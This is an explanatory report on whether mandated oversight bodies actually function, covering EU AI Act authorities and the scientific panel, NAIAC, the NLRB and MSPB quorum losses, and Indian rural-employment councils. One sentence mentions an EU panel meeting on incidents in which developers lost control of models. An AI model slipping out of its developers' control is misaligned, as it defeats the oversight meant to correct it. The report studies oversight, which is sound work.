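# Mandated AI Oversight Bodies and Safety Officers: Whether They Are Formed, Meet, Are Funded and Are Independent

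## What a mandate creates, and how to tell whether the body works

Mandated AI oversight bodies are regulators, expert panels, committees and officers required by a law, a regulation or a binding settlement. They check what AI developers and users do, or advise the people who check. Most are new. The US Congress ordered a national advisory committee on AI in a January 2021 law. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, entered into force in August 2024 and relies on several authorities, boards and panels. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the largest AI models, adds an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services that must report every year, according to GovTech's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*.

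A law that "establishes" an oversight body creates a legal entity, which has no members until somebody appoints them. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) established a scientific panel to support the AI Act on 7 March 2025. The panel then had no members for almost fifteen months. The Commission advertised for them on 16 June 2025, in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and named them on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

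Congress often orders an official to set up a body instead of creating it directly. For example, it told the Secretary of Commerce to establish the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President, and to appoint its members, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), which contains the general rules for such committees, recognises four origins: Congress requires the committee, the President directs it, Congress permits it, or an agency decides to have one. Only the first two oblige the agency to form the committee. A statute that mentions a committee therefore requires it only if the text says "shall" rather than "may".

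### Five kinds of body

Five kinds turn up again and again in AI law and in the settlements and promises around it.

- An enforcement authority can investigate and punish. Under the AI Act each member state's market surveillance authority may request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines, as Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains.
- An advisory panel gives expert opinions that bind nobody. The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks).
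- A safety committee inside a firm reviews the firm's own safety decisions, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does.
- A safety officer is a named person whom a rule makes responsible for safety or compliance. The nearest public example is the chief AI officer that US federal agencies must have, one of 94 AI duties listed in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The fit is loose, because the post also covers getting agencies to use more AI.
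- A dedicated fund is money that a law sets aside for one purpose and keeps apart from the general budget. Clear AI examples are scarce. The National Science Foundation's duty to finance a network of AI research institutes, also on GAO's list, comes close, but it is a spending programme and depends on ordinary budget votes.

Funds belong here, although they are not strictly bodies, because a legislature also creates them by statute and can then leave them without money, just as it can leave a body without members. The kinds also differ in how much has to happen before they exist in practice. A government can give enforcement to a regulator that already has offices and staff, while a panel of outside experts has to be set up from scratch. An officer needs only one appointment, but the post is vacant again if that person resigns.

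### Bodies that the law requires and bodies that someone chose

Some of the best-known AI bodies began without any mandate. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute by executive decision, as a Commerce Department office that studied the risks of AI systems. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards AI's commercial potential while keeping some safety evaluation, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. He needed no vote in Congress. The unit has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish such a centre in law, requiring the Secretary to set it up within 60 days of enactment.

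Advisory committees offer a cleaner comparison, because the same department had both discretionary and statutory committees at the same time. The Secretary of Commerce ended fourteen discretionary committees on 28 February 2025, saying they had fulfilled their purposes, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*. Four more, three of them presidential, expired that September without renewal. NAIAC, which was established by statute, stayed on the department's list. A General Services Administration committee studying government use of AI had no statutory protection, and its members learned by email on 25 February 2025 that it had been ended, The Fulcrum reported. Across the science agencies, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group for researchers, counted 150 committees that the government terminated in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *The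 U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

A mandate changes who has to act to abolish a body. A minister can close a discretionary committee with a letter, and a company's directors can vote to drop a promised safety committee unless a regulator has written the promise into a binding settlement. Abolishing a body required by statute takes another statute. This helps the body survive a change of government or board, but it does very little to keep it active. In July 2026, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee's official page at NIST, listed no upcoming meetings, and anyone who wanted the names of the committee's current members had to request them in writing.

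### From statute to first decision

Eight steps lie between a statute and a body's first decision, and someone can delay each one. The steps overlap, and their order varies by country.

The legislature decides when a law takes effect, and it can phase in the law's duties over several years or postpone them later. Some laws also need secondary rules before anything else can happen. For the EU panel, the Commission drafted these rules and member states had to approve them. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that governments used that vote to press for national quotas, and worries that small states might not have a specialist in the most advanced models to send. The final rules guarantee each member state at least one expert, provided a qualified candidate applies, and reserve at least four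 fifths of the seats (48 of 60) for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

Designation is the legal act of naming the authority that will enforce a law. It can stall when ministries compete for the role or when parliament delays the bill. Ireland's enterprise minister designated the country's AI authorities by regulation on 25 July 2025, as Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* notes, eight days before the EU deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* distinguishes designation from a press announcement. The distinction matters because the chosen agency has no power to enforce the law until its designation is legally in place.

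Whoever appoints a body's members can also leave its seats empty. Applications for the EU panel closed on 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so the Commission took another eight and a half months to name the 60 members. In the United States, Commerce introduced NAIAC's first 27 members about fifteen months after the law that ordered the committee, in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Delays this long come largely from recruiting outsiders. The EU's AI Board consists of one representative per member state, and governments could send people they already employed. It held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024, forty days after the Act entered into force, as tportal's *Odbor za umjetnu inteligenciju započeo s radom na prihvaćanju AI-ja u Uniji*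 reported.

Budget and hiring usually depend on institutions outside the body. A legislature approves the money, and a finance ministry or host department decides how fast to release it and whether to open posts. The EU panel has no budget or staff of its own. The AI Office and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supply its secretariat, and the Commission reimburses travel only as far as its departments' funds allow. Under the Commission's rules, members earn a fee for tasks the AI Office requests. They may also start work on a warning on their own initiative, but that work is unpaid.

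The body then needs rules of procedure, which settle how it votes and who may convene it. The EU panel adopts its rules by simple majority, but only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them, so the AI Office influences this step too. The American equivalent is a charter. Under the rules in eCFR, a federal advisory committee may not meet or take any action until an agency official has filed one. An agency employee, the Designated Federal Officer, must call or approve every meeting and attend all of it, and may adjourn it in the public interest. An agency can therefore keep a committee inactive without abolishing it, simply by not calling meetings, and these rules give nobody a right to sue.

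The EU panel's dependence on the AI Office matters most for the first action. The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. A majority of all members must back an alert, which is 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or act, and it closes the alert if it decides against. It can also ask for more information, and the two weeks do not run until it has the answer. A third of the members (20 on a full panel) must authorise any request for documents from a developer, and the AI Office may still refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons.

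The panel had completed much of this process by the autumn of 2026. According to the European Commission, its members had nominated a chair and a vice-chair, and on 9 October they held a special meeting on topics that included incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission's early November account of the panel mentioned no alerts or published opinions.

### Five tests

A body is formed when a law has designated it and it has enough members or leaders in post to make valid decisions. For a board, that number is usually a quorum, the minimum who must be in post or present. A board can therefore be formed while some seats are empty, though a chair alone is normally not enough.

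The body is meeting if it convenes with a quorum as often as its law or its own rules require, and deals with the business the law gave it. It is funded if it has money for the current year that it can count on and spend on its own tasks, whether from an appropriation (money a legislature votes, usually for one year), fees on the firms it regulates or a dedicated fund. It is staffed if people other than its members work for it, with enough hours and the right skills. It is independent if it decides without direction from government or industry. Formal independence means legal protection, such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal, while actual independence depends on how the body acts. A body can have one without the other.

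The tests need some adjustment for a single officer, who has no quorum. Checking whether the officer actually reviews anything and has someone to report to replaces checking whether a body meets.

Seats, money, staff and legal protections are inputs, and meetings are the activity they make possible. Anyone can already count seats and meetings, but effectiveness has to be judged separately, by outputs and outcomes. Outputs are what the body produces, such as inspections, orders and reports. Outcomes are changes in the world, above all fewer harms from AI. People care about outcomes, but changes in them are hard to interpret. Harms may fall because developers built better models, or seem to fall because firms stopped reporting them. Outputs can also be hard to interpret, since orders may rise because the regulator is busier or because the industry is behaving worse.

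The tests are probably necessary for sustained oversight. A board without a quorum cannot take a valid decision, and an authority without engineers cannot evaluate a model. There are some exceptions, since unpaid experts can write a report that a government acts on, and a firm may improve its conduct because it expects an authority that has yet to hire anyone. The tests are not sufficient. The EU panel could have all 60 members, meet every month, be well paid and send regular alerts to an AI Office that closed every one. A regulator could also pass all five tests and spend its time on the wrong risks. Failure on the tests is therefore stronger evidence than success. A body that fails most of them is very unlikely to be overseeing anything, while a body that passes them still has to show that its oversight is effective.

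### An invented board

Suppose a state passes a law that creates a seven-member AI safety board, sets a quorum of four, and requires the board to meet every quarter. The minister appoints the members for fixed terms. A year later, four members are serving, they have met once, and the state budget has no line for the board. An official from the ministry takes the minutes alongside her other work.

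| Test | The facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formed | Four of seven seats filled, quorum of four | Passes, barely |
| Meeting | One meeting out of four | Fails |
| Funded | No budget line | Fails |
| Staffed | One part-time official on loan | Fails |
| Independent | Fixed terms in law, but the minister controls the staff and three empty seats | Some formal independence; actual independence unknown |

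The board only just passes the first test. With four members and a quorum of four, one illness cancels a meeting and one resignation leaves the board unable to act. If the law had set the quorum at five, the board would fail this test too. A single meeting is also not enough to judge the board's actual independence, because nobody has yet seen it disagree with the minister.

The ministry's annual report could still contain this passage: "The AI Safety Board, established under the Act, advises the minister on risks from advanced AI. Its members bring expertise from universities and industry. The board convened during the year." Every sentence is true, but a reader would need the number of filled seats, the dates of meetings, the amount spent and a list of decisions to see that the board barely functions.

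Real reports use the same vocabulary, with no intent to mislead. In September 2025 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described NAIAC as "Established in April 2022" and listed its duties, from advice on competitiveness to the oversight of AI systems. GAO aimed to describe what each federal AI group is for, and the entry does so accurately. But it gives no meeting dates, budget or staff numbers, so it would have been the same if the committee had not met since 2022. NAIAC had in fact done real work that year. Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) records that on 28 January the committee voted for a draft report to the incoming administration on ten areas of AI policy.

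## Are the bodies formed? Designation, appointment and quorum

Designation, appointment and quorum can each fail separately. A government can give a body legal power but appoint no members, or it can appoint members and staff without giving the body legal power.

An agency can have offices, money and staff and still be waiting for its designation. By June 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure had published recommendations on how to supervise AI. But according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national authorities under the AI Act, the bill that would name them as coordinators was still a draft, so neither could yet enforce the Act.

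Appointment puts a named person into a seat. For senior US boards, the president nominates someone, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the new member takes an oath. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed two members of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between private employers, workers and unions. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reported that they took the oath nearly three weeks later, and the Board still could not issue rulings until then.

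Most boards can work with a few vacancies, up to the number of seats minus the quorum. The NLRB has five seats and a quorum of three, so it can work with at most two vacancies. A board can also lack a quorum when every seat is filled, because members may be ill or may have to step aside from a case in which they have an interest.

### How long a board lasts without new members

A hypothetical board has five seats, a quorum of three and five-year terms, one of which ends each year. It starts year 1 with every seat full, and nobody replaces members who leave. Some boards have a holdover rule, which lets members stay on after their terms end until a successor arrives.

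| At the end of | Members left, no holdover | Members left, holdover of up to one year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 2 (quorum lost) | 3 |
| Year 4 | 1 | 2 (quorum lost) |
| Year 5 | 0 | 1 |

Without holdovers, the board can no longer make decisions at the end of year 3, although it still has two members, one with two years left to serve. In general, a board with *n* seats, a quorum of *q* and one term ending each year can keep its quorum for *n* − *q* + 1 years without new appointments or holdovers. For this board, a quorum of four would shorten that period to two years, and a quorum of two would extend it to four.

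A one-year holdover lets members serve for up to a year after their terms expire, which can preserve the board's quorum for that long. If the rule sets no limit, the board can lose its quorum only through deaths, resignations and dismissals. But a member on holdover has no fixed term left, so the government can end that member's service as soon as it has a successor ready. This gives the member a reason not to annoy the government.

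An early resignation can bring forward the date when the board stops making decisions, depending on how long the member had left to serve. If the member with the longest time left resigns in year 1, that happens at the end of year 2. The date does not change if the member who resigns was due to leave at the end of year 1 anyway.

If the government stops making appointments, a board with staggered terms loses its quorum two years earlier than one whose terms all end together. If all five terms ran together, the board would keep its quorum for the full five years and then lose every member on the same day. Staggering prevents that and makes it harder for one government to choose the whole board, but it requires an appointment every year.

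### The Merit Systems Protection Board

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from US federal employees against dismissal and other discipline. It has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. It had no quorum from 7 January 2017 to 3 March 2022, according to MSPB's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*, and for part of that time it had no members.

Its staff kept working. The Board had long ago delegated the first hearing of each case to administrative judges, and MSPB's *FAQs Absence of Board Quorum* (2019) explained that these judges could still issue initial decisions. If neither side asked for a review, the judge's decision became final and the parties could take it to court. If either side did ask, the case waited at the Board until it had two members again. The losing side could therefore delay a final decision for years by filing a petition, however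 weak its arguments.

By March 2022, 3,793 cases were waiting, about 60 for each month of the gap. The new members began with cases that would set precedents or affect many others, settled cases, and many of the oldest cases. They decided only 528 cases in their first almost seven months, and lost several weeks in autumn 2023 when the Board moved to a new electronic filing system. By spring 2024 they were deciding more than 330 cases a month.

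Half of the inherited cases were still waiting at the end of August 2023, almost eighteen months after the Board regained its quorum. In the year from October 2023, the Board was still concentrating on its 1,000 oldest cases, all from before December 2019. It had 226 inherited cases left in September 2024 and nine on 31 March 2025, so it took three years to clear nearly all of the backlog from five years without a quorum. New appeals made up only about a fifth of the 4,852 cases the Board decided in those three years.

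The Board then lost its quorum again. One member retired in February 2025, and the removal of another left Henry Kerner as the only member, according to Mondaq (2025), a site that republishes law firms' articles. About 1,300 petitions were pending on 1 September 2025, roughly a third of the 2022 backlog, although the Board had lacked a quorum for only months. Some of those petitions probably arrived while it still had one. On 7 October the Senate confirmed James Woodruff as the second member. The quorum is two, so the Board would lose it again if either member left.

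### The National Labor Relations Board

President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the NLRB, late on 27 January 2025. This left the Board with two members, one fewer than it needs for a quorum under a 2010 Supreme Court ruling (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Stymies Labor Board by Firing Democrat Gwynne Wilcox*, 2025). An appeals court ordered her return on 7 April, but the Supreme Court blocked the order two days later (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing NLRB Board Member Gwynne Wilcox*, 2025). NLRB members cannot stay on after their terms end, so the chair, Marvin Kaplan, left when his term ended on 27 August. The Board then had a single member for only the second time in ninety years (Bloomberg Law, *Labor Board Chair's Term Ending Means an NLRB of One for Now*, 2025).

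The quorum returned on 7 January 2026, according to NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). Some later accounts, including National Law Review's *Trump's Latest NLRB Pick Could Swing Biden-Era Precedent* (2026), put it in late 2025, probably because they count from the Senate's vote. But a confirmed nominee cannot vote on cases before taking the oath. The Board had lacked a quorum for just over eleven months, except for a short period during the court fight.

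Its effects show up in the NLRB's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. The Board issued 86 decisions in contested cases, 67% fewer than the year before, nearly all of them in the first four months. The median age of its pending cases rose from 154 days to 245, against a target of 180. The Board also aims to close 90% of its oldest disputes over union representation each year, and it closed 94% in 2024 but 43% in 2025.

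The rest of the agency carried on much as before, largely because of standing delegations that the Board adopted in 2011 and that take effect whenever it loses its quorum. They let the chief administrative law judge and the executive secretary rule on various motions and requests, and such rulings fell by only 14%. They also let the general counsel, who prosecutes cases, approve requests to federal courts for temporary injunctions. The acting general counsel, William Cowen, approved five while the Board had no quorum.

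Most labour cases never reach the Board's members. The agency received 22,497 cases in the year, and its regional offices settled almost 97% of the unfair-practice charges in which they found merit. The Economic Policy Institute (2025) found that regional directors closed about as many cases in 2025 as in recent years.

People inside the agency disagreed about the damage. In the annual report, the Board says the lack of a quorum significantly limited its ability to fulfil its mission, while Cowen calls worries about the agency's functioning overstated. He was arguing against a New York law allowing the state's public employment board to run union elections and decide private-sector cases whenever the NLRB lacks a quorum. The NLRB sued to block the law in September 2025.

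Cowen is right about the volume of work, and the Board about the cases that only its members can close. Those cases have an outsized effect because they set the rules that regional staff apply to the rest. Some employers may also have settled because they expected the Board to return, and might have been less willing to settle if the gap had been permanent.

Recovery was faster than at the MSPB. The NLRB's members cut their pending cases from 591 to 381 in the first five months of 2026, according to the chairman's testimony in NLRB's *ICYMI* (2026). They disposed of 352 cases and received 150 new ones. (Those figures would leave 389, and the agency does not explain the difference.)

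According to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Staff Exodus Hinders Board From Digging Out of Backlog*, Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel under President Biden, had warned that the backlog might grow even with a quorum because so many judges and senior staff had left. The early figures don't support her warning, but the members started with elections, the oldest cases and what the chairman called "low-hanging fruit", so the remaining cases may take longer.

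With a quorum, the NLRB could decide cases under existing law between January and August 2026, but it would not change that law. By custom, the Board overrules its own precedents only with three votes in favour, and the two Republican members who joined in January kept to this custom.

It then nearly lost its quorum a second time. David Prouty's term was due to end on 27 August 2026, which would have left two members. On 7 August, the day it planned to leave for its summer recess until September, the Senate confirmed Prouty for a new term and James Macy as a new member, as Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) recorded.

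The NLRB now has four members, one more than it needs for a quorum, and one vacant seat. Each term belongs to the seat and runs even while the seat is empty, so when James Murphy took office in January 2026, he had less than two years left of a five-year term that ends in December 2027. The other three members' terms end in December 2029, August 2030 and August 2031. If nobody else is appointed, the Board will drop to three members in December 2027 and lose its quorum in December 2029. In its first published decision after regaining a quorum, the Board said that regional directors may keep using their delegated powers if the quorum lapses again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026).

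The experience of the two boards suggests that the harm from a lost quorum depends on how long it lasts and on what others can do in the meantime. Both boards had judges or regional directors who could decide most cases without them. Most new AI panels have no such officials. If the EU's scientific panel had too few members to back an alert, its secretariat could not send one for it, and no lower officials would be hearing ordinary cases. An AI board that loses its quorum is therefore likely to stop more completely than either of these boards did, unless its founding law says who may act in its place.

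### Counting the EU's national authorities

The delays in AI enforcement in Europe have come at the designation stage. Quorum has not been the main problem, because most governments have given the work to existing agencies, or plan to, and these agencies already have people in post.

Article 70 of the AI Act required every member state to have two kinds of national competent authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale. Each state must also choose one of its market surveillance authorities as its single point of contact.

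Three counts show how far governments had got in forming these bodies during 2026. Marcelin used the Commission's list of contact points. The Future of Life Institute reviewed each national law and bill. The latest figures come from ot.gr, a Greek business news site, which relayed a Politico report and attributed the numbers to the Commission.

| Date | What the source counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
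| March 2026 | Contact points on the Commission's list (Marcelin) | 8 of 27 |
| 17 June 2026 | States that had designated both kinds of authority (Future of Life Institute) | 9 complete, 12 partial, 6 with none |
| November 2026 | States that had missed the deadline and were still not finished (ot.gr) | 16 late, of which 10 had a provisional choice and 6 had none |

These figures are not directly comparable because each source measured something different. A state can name its contact point and still lack a notifying authority, as Spain did in June. On a generous reading, the number of states that had finished rose from nine in June to eleven in November. Even with eleven finished, most EU states were still late more than fifteen months after the deadline.

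The two later counts, from June and November, each include six states with no authority, but only Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia appear in both. The other two were Estonia and Greece in June, and Hungary and Slovakia in November.

Hungary is the hardest to explain. The Institute counted its designations as complete in June, because a 2025 government decree had named the Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority and the national accreditation body as notifying authority. By November the Commission apparently counted Hungary among the states that had designated no authority. Perhaps Hungary never formally notified the Commission, or perhaps a later change in government departments undid the designations. Neither source includes a reason, so it is safer to treat Hungary's status as disputed for now.

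The Institute and the Commission may classify Slovakia differently only because their methods differ. In June Slovakia had a draft law that named its authorities, which was enough for the Institute to score it as partial. The Commission's middle category requires a provisional decision, and the Commission may not have counted a draft as one. Estonia and Greece dropped off the list of states with nothing in place. Estonia's removal probably reflects little real progress, since its government still planned to leave the necessary decisions to the next parliament.

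Denmark, Italy, Slovenia and Finland all count as "complete", but only Denmark met the deadline. Its law took effect on the day of the deadline, while Italy's followed in October 2025, Slovenia's in November 2025 and Finland's in January 2026.

The choice between one authority and many does not explain the delays well. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, Ireland spread market surveillance over fifteen existing bodies, and both countries finished designating their authorities. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but in June 2026 it still needed a law to name its notifying authority. Poland has chosen the slowest route, which is to create a new commission on the development and safety of AI. Its lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026, but the commission will also need members, so Poland could finish designating its authority and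 then be late in appointing the people to run it.

Governments did much better with another duty under the same Act, which was to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. All 27 had done so by June 2026. They only had to publish a list of bodies that already had their own powers, whereas market surveillance usually needs a national law that grants new powers and sets fines, and parliaments are slow to pass one.

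### The reasons governments give

Estonia has explained its delay most openly. Its justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, responded to the Commission's criticism in ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She said the delay was partly due to the EU amending its AI laws in the meantime, and that the necessary decisions could come early in the next parliament's term. She also argued that a single EU authority should supervise AI.

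The first reason cannot explain why a government missed the deadline for naming authorities, because the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, three months after that deadline. The amendments may explain why a government that was already late chose to wait, to avoid passing a law and then having to rewrite it.

Parliamentary calendars are a more convincing explanation, because they affected governments that had already decided. The German cabinet adopted a bill on 10 February 2026 that gives both roles to the Federal Network Agency, but in June the bill still lacked the required approval of both chambers of parliament. In Portugal, a state secretary announced the market surveillance authority in September 2025, but nine months later the country still had no notifying authority. Calendars do not excuse every government, though, since every parliament had a full year between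 the Act's entry into force and the deadline, and Denmark legislated in that time.

The case for central supervision is that small states struggle to hire AI specialists and that 27 authorities may read the same rule differently. Marcelin notes that researchers expect uneven enforcement for this reason. Amendments the Commission proposed in 2025 would move some supervision to its AI Office, mainly for AI inside very large platforms and search engines and for systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

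However, many AI systems will be parts of medical devices, machines or bank software, which national regulators already know. Finland designated its energy, transport and medicines agencies, perhaps partly for this reason. Finland also tests Pakosta's argument, because it shows that a government can campaign to change a law while obeying it. According to her, Finland's prime minister has led the push for EU-level supervision together with Estonia, yet Finland's own authorities have been in place since January 2026.

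### What happens to enforcement in the meantime

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so missing national authorities do not affect them. Its powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The gap affects enforcement of the Act's bans on harmful uses of AI and its transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office, the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement, depending on the system and where it is used. Firms everywhere in the EU must comply, but in a state with no market surveillance authority, no national body can use the Act to demand a firm's documents, test its system or fine it. New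 bans on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI-generated child abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. States that still have no authority on that date will be unable to enforce these bans themselves under the Act.

The largest part of the national authorities' work has not begun, because the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The postponement makes the delay in designating authorities less harmful than it first appears, and probably makes governments less worried about it.

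But notifying authorities have less time than those dates suggest. Before the makers of some high-risk products can sell them, a notifying authority has to approve testing bodies, and those bodies have to assess the systems. A state that names its notifying authority in late 2027 will comply with the law, but too late to be of much use to firms that want a local testing body.

### What the Commission has done about it

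The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a government by sending a letter of formal notice, which the government has two months to answer. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission may issue a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply with EU law (*EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action*, The Brussels Times, 2026). It can then take the government to the EU's Court of Justice.

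The Commission's known steps on the AI Act are informal. It criticised Estonia and told it to hurry, and it confirmed to journalists how many states were late. In November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to ask the Commission to open formal proceedings against the states concerned. Proceedings were probably not already open, since he was asking for them, but the letter is only indirect evidence. The Commission's public register of infringement decisions would show whether any had been opened.

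The Commission has enforced other laws sometimes quickly and sometimes very slowly. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, each state had to name a national coordinator by 17 February 2024. The Commission sent its first formal letters that April, and in May 2025 it referred five states to the Court for failing to name a coordinator or to give it proper powers. It sends letters about as quickly when governments are late in writing EU directives into national law. In 2026, it did so roughly two months after deadlines in late May, in one case writing to all 27 member states.

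The Deforestation Regulation, which aims to keep goods linked to forest loss off the EU market, is the discouraging example. Governments had to name authorities to enforce it by 30 December 2023. The Commission sent formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland on 19 November 2026, almost three years later, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Governments must notify the Commission of the authorities they choose, which makes a missing notification easy to see, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the delay. The EU had meanwhile postponed the Regulation's main duties more than once, which may have made the missing authorities seem less urgent. It has now also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

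Bulgaria received a letter even though it had named authorities for every product the Deforestation Regulation covers except rubber. By that standard, a state that has a market surveillance authority but no notifying authority could face the same procedure as a state that has neither. If the Commission took as long over the AI Act as it did over the Deforestation Regulation, the first letters would go out in June 2028, about six months after the rules for most high-risk systems begin to apply.

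## How often the bodies meet, and what meetings show

A statutory meeting requirement is a legal rule that a body must meet a minimum number of times in a given period, usually a year. People often confuse four numbers: how many meetings the law requires, how many the body holds, how many reach a quorum, and how many produce a decision.

Suppose a board must meet four times a year but meets only three times. Two of those meetings have a quorum. The board makes a decision at one of the two, and at the other its members only listen to presentations.

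A board can satisfy a requirement to meet twice a year by holding both meetings in December, but a requirement to meet every six months would prevent this.

Counting a body's decisions takes some judgement, but the ones worth counting are those on the tasks the law gave it, such as adopting an opinion or refusing an experiment. Procedural votes aren't oversight. Most meetings open with members approving the agenda, for example, and the European Data Protection Board did so unanimously at its January 2026 plenary, according to its minutes (EDPB (2026)).

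### India's employment guarantee councils

A 2005 Indian law promised every rural household at least 100 days of paid manual work a year. It relied on a Central Employment Guarantee Council and on a council in each state to monitor the scheme. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, checked how the scheme worked from April 2007 to March 2012. Its *Performance Audit of Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme* (2013) sampled 3,848 village councils in 28 states and four union territories.

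Zee News reported that the auditors called monitoring at the central level "unsatisfactory". The law required the Central Council to set up a national system for evaluating and monitoring the scheme, but after six years it had not done so. Its only monitoring was 13 ad hoc visits by members to six states, and it did not follow up on any of them.

Later state audits show how many meetings were required and how many were held. The CAG of India examined Rajasthan and Chhattisgarh in separate reports, both covering the five years from 2019 to 2024.

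| Body | Rule | Required in five years | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan state council | Every six months | 10 | 0 |
| Chhattisgarh state council | At least one a year | 5 | 1 |
| Chhattisgarh State Level Empowered Committee | At least two a year | 10 | 0 |

The three bodies were legally required to hold at least 25 meetings in total but held one. Two states are too few to estimate a national rate, but they show how far a body can fall behind its legal duty without anyone closing it.

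The main problem was missed meetings rather than failure to form the councils. Rajasthan and Jharkhand had both set up their councils by March 2006, though Jharkhand did so 11 months after the scheme began. Rajasthan's council last met on 5 July 2016. The audit attributes the missed meetings to delays in replacing the non-government members, whose terms ended in March 2022, and to the change of government after the 2023 state election. Both happened too late to explain why the council did not meet in the five and a half years before March 2022.

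The official in charge of the scheme accepted in July 2024 that the council had held no meetings and made no suggestions. Yet the state legislature received the annual reports on time. Preparing those reports was one of the council's duties, so officials presumably wrote them without it. A legislator who checked only that a report had arrived would have had no reason to suspect the council was inactive.

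CAG of India described the rest of the monitoring in Chhattisgarh as "largely non-functional" too. The state had not formed its district cells for checking the quality of works, and village registers were incomplete or missing. It had also spent only ₹42.55 crore of the ₹58.68 crore set aside for social audits, in which local people check the scheme's records. The auditors concluded that the missed meetings had weakened monitoring. It's hard to be sure of this, since a government that neglects its council may neglect everything else as well. But the findings do count against the possibility that other parts of the system had taken over the council's work.

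In 2013 the auditors of one state scheme sensibly recommended that the government prescribe a quorum and a meeting frequency for its council. Rajasthan already had a rule on frequency, but its council ignored it for years, and auditors documented the problem about eight years after the last meeting. For such a rule to work, someone probably has to notice a missed meeting soon afterwards and be able to do something about it.

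According to Mathrubhumi, a new rural employment law, the Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, 2025, replaced the old one on 1 July 2026. Any councils that work under the new Act will need to be counted separately.

### Biosafety committees and their minutes

The auditors in India could demand official files, but outsiders usually depend on minutes. A survey of American biosafety committees shows that outsiders may learn little from those minutes.

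An institutional biosafety committee reviews potentially risky experiments at a university, hospital or company. Since 1976, scientists at institutions with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have generally needed such a committee's approval before they alter the DNA of a laboratory organism. In 2004 Edward Hammond, an activist who ran a small group called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 of these committees to ask for their minutes, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

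Fewer than 5% of the committees provided what the Sunshine Project considered an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. That article says the study covered 439 committees, so at most 21 would have passed. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a repost of an article from the same year, says Hammond evaluated 218 committees at colleges and universities. The three totals may describe the first round of letters, the final survey and its academic part, but the accounts don't say so.

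The result measures access to records. A committee that sends no minutes may never have met, may have met without taking minutes, or may have good minutes that it refuses to release. Only the first possibility would mean that nobody reviewed the experiments. The Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons research, also assigned the rating itself.

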